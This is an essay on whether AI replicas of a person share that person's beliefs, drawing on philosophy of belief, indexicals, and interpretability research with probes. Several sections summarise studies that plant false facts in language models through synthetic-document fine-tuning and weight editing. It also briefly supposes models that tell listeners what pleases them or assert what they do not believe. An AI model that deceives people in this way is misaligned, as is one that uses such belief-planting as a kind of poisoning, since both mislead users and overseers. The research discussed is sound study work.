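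The problem of tacit belief is about which representations a mind keeps stored when it isn't using them. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Schwitzgebel describes Cynthia, who has a few beers in her fridge. She believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles, and presumably also that there are fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on forever. Even leaving out the large numbers, if her beliefs about the beer can vary in nine ways, such as brand, place and price, with ten possibilities for each, she has 10⁹, or a billion, of them. Storing just one percent would take ten million representations about the beer.

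Representationalists usually respond by distinguishing core beliefs, which people store, from tacit beliefs, which they can quickly derive. If Cynthia has stored that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, she can derive most of the rest. But this definition of tacit belief is too broad. Most readers know that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so they can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3. Few of them believed it before they did the sum. Schwitzgebel says they were only disposed to believe it.

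Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could distinguish stored beliefs from derived ones. All else being equal, deriving something should take longer than retrieving it, so someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should take longer to agree that there are fewer than 127 than to agree that there are eight. They concede that speed alone proves little, since people may be slow to recall an old password they have certainly stored. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate the time it takes to derive a belief from the time it takes to understand the sentence.

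These two problems seriously damage the idea that each belief is a separate stored sentence. They do less damage to a more modest representationalism, on which Mara's many beliefs about the bridge all depend on a shared body of structured information, perhaps partly like a map. But a representationalist of this kind still has to say which consequences of that information Mara actually believes. The natural answer is that she believes the ones she is ready to use without working them out, and that readiness sounds very much like a disposition.

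The last problem is gradual belief. In college, Schwitzgebel knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Over the years he became unable to recall it but could still pick it out from a list, then did that less and less reliably until he couldn't do it at all. At no single moment did he stop believing that this was the man's name. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a representation can gradually become harder to reach while it remains stored. This explains forgetting well, and it fits the fact that people often recognize names they can't recall. It works less well for beliefs that people acquire slowly. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* gives the example of young children learning that objects still exist when nobody can see them. A child may pass one fair test of this belief months before passing another, and it seems arbitrary to pick a day on which the child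 acquired it.

Both sides can apply these points to replicas. If an engineer searched Mara's replica for a single item that meant "the old bridge is unsafe" and found none, that would not show that the replica lacked the belief, because Mara may not have such an item in her head either. A fair representationalist test would check whether the replica uses organized information about the bridge across many different questions.

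### Belief and "schmelief"

Schwitzgebel's other argument is about why people have the word "belief". He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who both find plaid dungarees hideous. They avoid them, feel the same revulsion and draw the same conclusions about people who wear them. But Jordan's mind has a different deep architecture, perhaps because she is an alien. Suppose we said that only Trina believes the dungarees are hideous, and that Jordan "schmelieves" it.

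We would soon want a word for what the two friends have in common, and Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve". It would be the more useful word for nearly every purpose. Someone choosing a friend's birthday present would need to know what she lululieves, but would have no reason to care about her architecture. It would also be the only word we could safely apply to a new acquaintance. Schwitzgebel concludes that lululief is what we meant by "belief" all along, or at least what we should have meant.

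A representationalist can answer that a word can be useful without picking out the most important kind of thing. "Jade" covers two different minerals, and the one word is enough for jewelers, but a geologist needs to tell the minerals apart. In the same way, psychologists might need separate words for Trina's state and Jordan's, even if nobody else did. This answer defends representationalism as a theory for psychologists, but it does little to show that Jordan doesn't believe what she appears to believe, which the representationalist objection to step 1 requires. For everyday use, Schwitzgebel's argument leaves dispositionalism the stronger view.

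It helps Mara's replica much less than it helps Jordan. Jordan has everything people care about when they ask what Trina believes, including the feelings, whereas a text-only replica shares only Mara's words. A stranger who wants directions could reasonably use the same word for Mara and the replica, since both will send him the long way round. Mara's daughter, who wants to know whether her mother will worry if she drives home over the bridge, would still need to ask about Mara herself.

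## Do language models contain the representations that belief would need?

For representationalists, whether Mara's replica believes that the bridge is unsafe depends on what happens inside it, which researchers can investigate. They have strong evidence that language models represent things in the world, but it is much less clear that a model speaking as a particular person represents that person's opinions as true.

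### Probes and interventions

A language model converts each word into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list in a series of steps, called layers, before it predicts the next word. These temporary numbers are the model's activations. Its weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it does these calculations.

Researchers can record and change any activation in a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this access helps make up for the limits of behavioral evidence. An economist can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but this wouldn't work on a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for a model's beliefs in its activations, much as one might scan the brain of someone considering a claim.

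The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that receives a model's activations but not the text that produced them. To make a truth probe, researchers feed the model many true and false sentences and record the activations *h* at the end of each one. The probe learns a multiplier *w* for each activation, and a constant *b*, so that

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

is high for true sentences and low for false ones. If there were only two activations, each sentence would be a point on a sheet of paper, and the multipliers would give the direction across the paper from the false sentences to the true ones. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but researchers speak of a "truth direction" in the same sense.

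A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes to match. They did this with Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The probes might have computed the board from traces of the earlier moves, even if the model never did. But when the researchers edited the activations to correspond to a different board, the model's moves suited the edited board.

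### Ruling out a look-up table

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether language models merely look up their replies, as Block's machine does. A lookup table has no answer for an input it doesn't contain. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 won't give the answer to 13 × 12.

Othello has four possible opening moves. The researchers trained another version of Othello-GPT on games that excluded one of these openings. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the original at its best. It could not have memorized replies to positions that were missing from its training data.

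In Yetman's other example, researchers gave a model 60 numerical color codes with their names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. The researchers then shifted all the codes together, which gave every color an unfamiliar code but kept the relations between colors the same. The model scored 36%, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. A grasp of how colors are related would still have helped in the shifted version, where memorized codes would have been useless.

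A critic might suggest that models use a looser kind of table that groups similar inputs together. Yetman describes a translation program that was never given the word "kitty" but treats it like "kitten" because the two words share several pairs of letters. Yetman replies that the program compares new words with stored features, which are representations. This is a fair reply, but it means that a representation may be as simple as a stored pair of letters. A program that stores pairs of letters has no beliefs about kittens, and Yetman leaves open whether any of a model's representations are beliefs.

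Yetman also argues that behavior alone can never prove that a system uses representations. For example, Maha might be driving home by a memorized route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. If she arrives with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or kept turning right.

Probes can also mislead. A very powerful probe might compute something that the model could not, so researchers prefer simple ones. If a probe doesn't find a representation, a better probe still might.

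### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a model internally represents claims as true or false and uses those representations to select its output. They propose four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which is a matter of degree.

The first is accuracy, which means that the marks should mostly be right about things the model ought to know. Otherwise they wouldn't help explain why it performs so well. Researchers can test this only on settled facts, and a probe may then track something that often goes along with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Herrmann and Levinstein found that earlier probes had this kind of problem. The probes worked on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but on a set of common facts their accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test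 included negations like "Paris is not the capital of France".

Coherence requires the marks to be consistent with one another. If a model marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model won't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. This condition isn't enough by itself either, because the opinions of most Westerners might also be fairly coherent.

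Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way on different subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers. There is some evidence that models don't meet this condition, since researchers have found different truth directions for affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include the condition partly for practical reasons, because researchers would struggle to find marks that varied from subject to subject. A representationalist could treat it as optional, since Mara would still believe that the bridge is unsafe if her brain marked truths about bridges differently from truths about numbers.

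The last condition is that the model uses these marks. If a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after researchers reverse its mark for "Umbrellas help keep people dry", that is evidence that it was using the mark. In general, though, use is hard to test without knowing a system's goals. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would tell a driver opposite things about the bridge, even though both would benefit from accurate beliefs about it.

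Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets all four conditions. Researchers can apply the accuracy condition even to a replica that has to share a person's mistakes, as Mara's would if she were wrong about the bridge. They can use ordinary facts to find out how the model marks truth, and then check how it marks the claim about the bridge.

### The case for representations, and doubts about action

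Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet philosophers' main conditions for representation. These conditions require internal states to carry information about the world, affect behavior, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection, which for a model is training. For example, researchers have read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 models. Other researchers traced the calculations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it chose possible rhymes before writing the line that led to them. The model also used the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. This suggests that it represented the sentences' meaning as well as their words, which matters if the object of belief is a proposition.

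The evidence about reasoning is more mixed. Researchers found that some models trained on games, navigation and logic puzzles performed well even though their internal representations of the task were not very coherent.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident that models have stable dispositions to act. Even for a representationalist, a representation has to guide behavior to be a belief, and a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the changes, and that models sometimes say things they don't believe. The second reply would not help a defender of Mara's replica much, because if the replica says whatever pleases its listener, its warning is poor evidence of what it believes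 about the bridge.

Some apparent failures have more innocent explanations. *Deflating Deflationism* gives the example of models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". They receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, so the mistake is more like misreading than an inability to count. But this kind of explanation wouldn't excuse a replica whose answer about the bridge changed whenever someone reworded the question.

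### From representations to attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a long-term goal he calls thought logging. A thought-logging system would list another system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes as they changed. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

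Chalmers suggests that a neural network would hold its standing attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. If so, a fine-tuned replica could keep a belief about the bridge in its weights between conversations. A prompted replica would have nothing about the bridge in its weights, so it could represent the bridge as unsafe only while processing Mara's letters.

A thought log would also have to distinguish beliefs from desires and from suppositions made for the sake of argument. To do this, researchers would have to look at a state's causes and effects. If a state of the replica is a belief that the bridge will collapse, evidence about the bridge should change that state, and the state should lead the replica to warn people.

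Current methods are far from thought logging. In one experiment, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when they gave it a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. Probes are limited in a different way, because researchers normally have to train one for each proposition. They could check whether Mara's replica represents the bridge as unsafe, but they wouldn't discover an opinion that nobody had thought to look for.

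### The bridge, or Mara's opinion of it?

If researchers found a state in Mara's replica that reliably led to warnings about the bridge, they would still not know whether the state represents that the bridge is unsafe or only that Mara thinks so.

To find out, researchers could train one probe on ordinary facts to detect what the model represents as true, and another on Mara's known opinions to detect what it represents her as accepting. They could then change each representation separately. If the replica stops giving its warning when they change only the representation of what is true, it was relying on the claim that the bridge is unsafe. If it stops only when they change the representation of Mara's opinion, it was reporting what she thinks. The replica might also resemble a neighbor who thinks the bridge is unsafe because Mara says so. In that case, changing its representation of her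 opinion would also change what it represents as true.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) probed models speaking as 15 characters from the past. Ten were historical people, such as Charles Darwin, and five were typical figures of their time. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether", and 120 other false statements, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected. On their truth scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

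Sturgeon and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each role in several ways. Fine-tuning it on 300 answers in a character's voice made it identify itself as that character 98% of the time, but raised the scores of the falsehoods that the character believed by only 0.05. They also had the model assert one of these falsehoods and then told it that many experts disagreed. It defended the falsehood only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would have accepted. It often backed down without leaving the role. Prompting, like fine-tuning, changed what the model said far more than what it represented as true.

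A larger effect came from a more thorough method, which trains a model on a written account of a character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself. The falsehoods scored 0.12 higher, and the model defended them 62% of the time. It also denied modern truths much more often than the original model. So taking on a character can begin to change what a model represents as true, at least if the training is thorough enough.

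Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, which suggests that the model can represent that Darwin would accept a claim without representing the claim as true. The researchers would have to intervene on these representations to show which one the model uses when it answers as Darwin. The truth probe might partly track how plausible a statement sounds, though its scores did help to predict which statements the model would defend.

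Historical characters are a hard test because the model was trained on a great deal of evidence that there is no aether. It has probably been given no information about Mara's bridge except her letters, so her opinion doesn't conflict with anything it learned earlier.

### Planting a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how deeply a model can come to believe a false fact that researchers plant in it. They used 24 false facts of four kinds, and in most experiments they planted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B:

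- events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries
- slightly earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022
- plausible technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. In the first, they wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. In the second, they edited the model's weights directly with a technique called AlphaEdit. In the third, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that another AI model had written as if the fact were true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

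They first tested whether the model used the fact in other tasks. After planting the false fact that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, for example, they asked it to program a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, and by having another model argue against the fact for four turns.

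Editing mostly failed even the first tests. Prompted models used the planted facts widely but often gave them up under pressure. Models trained on documents usually kept them, except for some of the obvious errors, and sometimes tried to convince the other model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one of the mixed cases, a model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text. A representationalist might say that the model has separate stores of beliefs, like the divided people Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss.

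Ordinary truth probes tended to classify a fact as true whether it came from a prompt or from documents. Slocum and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell true claims from false ones, including the planted ones. These probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but they missed all the document-trained facts about events after the end of the training data, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. The model seems to have represented the facts they missed much as it represented things it had learned normally. Even when the probes detected a falsehood, the model may have believed it, because the probes may have detected quirks of the artificial documents, such as an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

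A prompt can have a deeper effect if engineers first train the model to accept the prompt's contents. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, each time putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new facts in that part. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new fact without mentioning the prompt in only 9% of its answers. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model's activations also showed little sign that it was treating the new facts as false. But when challenged, it still gave up a fact more readily than a model trained on documents about that fact alone.

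### What these results suggest for replicas

None of these experiments used a replica of a living person, so applying them to Mara's replica is an extrapolation. An ordinary prompted replica would probably apply her opinion of the bridge to questions about buses and school trips, but it might abandon that opinion under pressure. If it did so where Mara would stand firm, its words would also fail to match hers.

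A fine-tuned replica has a better chance of representing the bridge as unsafe. The claim resembles the facts that Slocum and colleagues found easiest to plant, because it contradicts nothing else the model has learned. But their documents came from many imaginary sources and presented the fact as common knowledge. Mara's letters are all in one voice, and a model could learn to imitate them by representing only that she thinks the bridge is unsafe. Engineers who wanted the replica to share her belief might do better to add inspection reports and news articles that describe the bridge as unsafe to the training data.

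Training on documents may not affect behavior as much as this suggests. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes models fine-tuned on either liberal or conservative conversations. The effects were weaker on questions further from politics, but the training still changed the models' behavior on a separate test of gender bias. Training other models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed their attitudes to these subjects but not their behavior on other tasks.

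This seems to conflict with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose models did use planted facts in other tasks. The kind of fact may explain the difference. Programming an oven requires choosing a temperature, but a fact about factory farming rarely determines what to do in another task. If the ICML result holds for replicas, training on Mara's conversations could affect a replica's behavior more than training on documents about the bridge would.

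Slocum and colleagues also point out that they planted isolated facts, not connected systems of belief or judgments of value. Mara's opinions about the bridge include both. She thinks that it is unsafe, that the council has known this for years, and that the council ought to pay for a new one.

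## If the replica has beliefs, are they the same beliefs as the person's?

Suppose that Mara's replica has beliefs, whichever theory of belief is right. When it says that the old bridge is unsafe, it may well believe just what she does. But the sentence "I piloted ships for thirty years" is true when Mara says it and seems false when the replica repeats it.

### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each trip around the counter. Finally Perry realized that he was the shopper, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart.

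Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he was ready to say "*I* am making a mess". He argues that no description of him could replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when.

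Perry concludes that what people believe is different from the belief state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same belief state, which leads them to check their own carts, but each has a belief about a different person. A bystander who thinks "that man is making a mess" believes the same thing about Perry as Perry does, but has no reason to check her own cart.

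Suppose a ship reaches Mara's town and needs a pilot:

| Speaker | Sentence | Whom it is about | True? | What the speaker does about the ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | "I piloted ships for thirty years" | Mara | Yes | Offers to take the wheel |
| Her neighbor | "Mara piloted ships for thirty years" | Mara | Yes | Fetches Mara |
| The replica, speaking for itself | "I piloted ships for thirty years" | The replica | No | Offers to take the wheel, but can't |
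| The replica, speaking for Mara | "I piloted ships for thirty years" | Mara | Yes | Suggests asking Mara |

The neighbor shares Mara's belief although he uses a different sentence. If the replica is speaking for itself when it uses her sentence, its belief is different from hers and false. If it is speaking for Mara, like a nurse reading one of her letters aloud, "I" refers to Mara and the sentence is true, but the replica believes it only in the way her neighbor does, as a fact about somebody else. On Perry's account, only Mara can believe this about Mara by being in the state that goes with "I".

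If the replica had an email account, its behavior could show whom it means by "I". Suppose a software fault makes it send every message to the council twice, and the council complains. It replies, as Mara would, "Sorry, I must have pressed the button twice." If it then checks its own outbox, it has realized that it is sending the duplicates. If it writes to Mara and asks her to be more careful, it is like Perry when he was following the trail of sugar and had not yet realized that he was the one spilling it.

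### Hume and Heimson

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses another of Perry's examples, which is closer to the case of a replica. Heimson thinks he is the philosopher David Hume and says, "I wrote the *Treatise*". Hume could have said this truly, but Heimson is wrong. Perry holds that the two men are in the same belief state but believe different things.

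Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, holds that Heimson and Hume believe the same thing. For Lewis, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and both men ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, though only Hume has it. Lewis argues that we say what people believe in order to describe the states in their heads that make them act as they do, so if Heimson's head matches Hume's in every relevant way, the two should count as having the same beliefs.

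On Lewis's view, a defender of the replica can say that it shares Mara's belief about her career. But the replica would share her beliefs about her own life only by being as deluded as Heimson. The case for shared beliefs is also weaker for the replica than for Heimson, because we know only that the replica matches Mara in what she says.

Some philosophers deny that first-person beliefs are special. Cappelen and Dever, who defend the view that language models have beliefs, argued in a 2013 book that "the entire topic is an illusion". *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* defends Perry's reply to them, and Perry (2022) still maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that essential indexicals exist. The replica's difficulty remains either way, because "I" can refer to a different speaker even if the word is otherwise ordinary.

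### The same bridge

Much of what Mara believes about the town has nothing to do with who she is. For these beliefs, the worry is that the replica's word "bridge" might not refer to the bridge she means, because the replica has never seen it.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that what a word refers to depends on its history, and that a speaker can refer to a thing without having experienced it. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of Shakespeare, whom people can talk about because a chain of speakers leads back to him. A similar chain links the replica to Mara's bridge through her letters. This chain can't determine whom "I" refers to, because "I" normally refers to whoever is using it.

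Identical systems can also have different beliefs because their histories differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet where the rivers contain a liquid that seems like water but has a different chemical formula. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart, a person there might have had a brain identical to someone's on Earth. Intuitively, though, only the person on Earth had beliefs about water. In the same way, suppose a pilot in another town wrote the same letters as Mara, word for word, about a different bridge. Engineers could make two identical replicas from the two sets of letters, and the replicas would have beliefs about different bridges.

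### Sharing part of a belief

For a dispositionalist, two believers can also match the same stereotype in different places. Mara has taught her five-year-old grandson to keep off the bridge. Here are eight of her dispositions, all typical of people who believe that a bridge is unsafe:

| Disposition | Replica | Grandson |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the bridge is unsafe if asked | Yes | Yes |
| Tells a friend not to cross | Yes | Yes |
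| Explains what is wrong with the piers | Yes | No |
| Concludes that the bus route should change | Yes | No |
| Quotes odds on the bridge lasting the winter | Yes | No |
| Goes the long way round | No | Yes |
| Steps back when the bridge creaks | No | Yes |
| Feels uneasy near it | Not shown | Yes |

The replica and the grandson each share five of the eight dispositions with Mara, but only two with each other. If sharing a belief means having enough dispositions in common, Mara might share a belief with the replica and with her grandson, while the replica and the grandson hardly share one at all. The count is only an illustration, since some dispositions matter more than others. But it shows that comparing two believers with each other is different from comparing either with the stereotype, and two in-between believers may match each other perfectly.

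Surrounding beliefs matter too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ani and Sanjay both believe salmon are fish, but Ani also thinks whales are fish. Atomists say they have exactly the same belief about salmon. Holists say the content of a belief depends on many related beliefs, so Ani's and Sanjay's beliefs about salmon are only similar. Holists can support this by imagining that Ani's views get gradually stranger, until by "fish" she means any animal in regular contact with Martians. By then she plainly doesn't share Sanjay's belief, and it would be arbitrary to pick one step at which she stopped sharing it.

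Dispositionalists tend to be holists, since a change in one belief affects the dispositions that go with others. Representationalists like Fodor, who compare beliefs to separate sentences in a box, find atomism more natural. They can also object to holism on the grounds that Shakespeare and a modern doctor both believe that blood is red, however much else they disagree about.

Holism partly supports the view that the replica shares Mara's belief about the bridge, because the replica says the same things as she does about piers, rust and the council. But Mara distrusts the bridge partly because she once felt it move. When the replica says "I felt it move", the first-person problem arises again. The replica's belief about the bridge may therefore be the same as hers even though one of its reasons is false.

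### Dennett's change of mind

People's beliefs also change, and a replica may share beliefs that the person used to hold. In the test by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, DigiDan's most popular answer about robots allowed that they could have beliefs, as Dennett had in the 1970s and 1980s, but Dennett's own answer in 2022 did not.

In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel describes a replica as a snapshot or an average of someone's output, but these are different things. Suppose Mara called the bridge safe in 80 letters and unsafe in her last 20, which she wrote after noticing the cracks. A replica that gives every letter equal weight might call the bridge safe four times out of five. Mara never had such a mixed opinion, since she was first sure the bridge was safe and later sure it wasn't. A snapshot made from the last 20 letters would agree with her now, but it would have much less to learn from.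 When a reader suggested giving recent writing more weight, Schwitzgebel agreed this should be possible but warned that relying too much on a small body of text could produce strange or unstable results.

Any claim that a replica shares someone's beliefs therefore needs a date. Even a replica that was perfect when it was made can become wrong as time passes. If Mara says in March that the council votes next month, she has to say "this month" in April and "last month" in May to keep the same belief. A replica that nobody updates goes on saying "next month", which soon becomes false. Perry compares this kind of mistake to that of Rip Van Winkle, who slept for twenty years and woke up still believing that he was a young man.

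Telling a replica the date may not be enough. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used language models to imitate people who had answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models usually recognized the dates and events they were given, but this information hardly improved their predictions. One model's accuracy stayed between 78.4% and 78.8% whichever details it was given. Zhang and Ma conclude that replicas are better at capturing a stable profile than at capturing change. According to *BeliefShift* (2026), the main tests of AI memory also neglect change, treating whatever a user once said as still true.

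### Changing one's mind by thinking

Aaron Zimmerman suggested to Schwitzgebel that Dennett changed his view just by thinking further, without any new information, and that an AI would have to ask itself questions to do the same. That ability would bring it closer to the kind of agency that Dennett came to consider essential to having a mind. Schwitzgebel connects this with Dennett's distinction between "Popperian" reasoners, who learn by testing hypotheses, and "Gregorian" reasoners, who can also build and use tools for thinking. He speculates that a Gregorian DigiDan, if allowed to develop, might have reached Dennett's later conclusion on its own.

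On a dispositional theory, a replica must also match a person's readiness to reconsider. Suppose Mara and her neighbor give the same answers about the new ferry today, but she would change her mind after an evening's thought and he would not. Their dispositions already differ, even if neither ever spends an evening thinking about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers go further and hold that nothing has beliefs unless it can update them rationally. Even without that requirement, a replica that could never reconsider would share less of Mara's belief than one that could.

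A perfect verbal replica of Mara would have this disposition in one sense. If a neighbor asked Mara to sleep on the question and answer in the morning, her answer would still be a response to words, so the replica would give it too. To do the same, an actual replica would need some process that does the thinking and a memory that stores the conclusion.

A replica that does keep developing may not develop as the person would. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz, describes a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote the person, but with too much novelty it would no longer sound like anyone in particular. Whether the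 replica shares the person's beliefs, though, depends on whether its new opinions are the ones the person would have reached.

### What Mara never said

Many of Mara's beliefs appear nowhere in her letters. She believes that the bridge is heavier than a bus, though she has never had any reason to say so. Such beliefs are a problem for the idea that people store each belief separately, but a replica will easily give the same answers as Mara, because they follow from things that almost everybody knows.

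Beliefs that a person keeps secret are much harder to replicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. A replica trained on his careful letters might praise the purges, matching his public statements but believing the opposite of what he believed. A perfect replica would also match what he would say in a freer country, or to someone he trusted completely. But his letters might contain no evidence of that, so an engineer could build the first replica and mistake it for a perfect one.

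Verbal matching can also preserve the gaps in what someone can say. If Mara can't recall the name of her first ship but would recognize it in a list, an accurate replica should also fail to recall the name but recognize it in a list. A replica that searched her letters and gave the name immediately would be more helpful but less like her.

Some of what Mara knows about the river never became words. She could explain parts of it if someone asked good questions, and a perfect replica could give the same explanations. But it would not have her feel for the current. Even if she said "now" when it was time to turn, she was responding to the river and not to words. Perry describes a hiker lost in a wilderness he wrote a guide to. He knows which trail leads out, but not that it is the one in front of him. Similarly, a replica put on a ship in Mara's river could be able to describe every bend and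 still not know which one was ahead.
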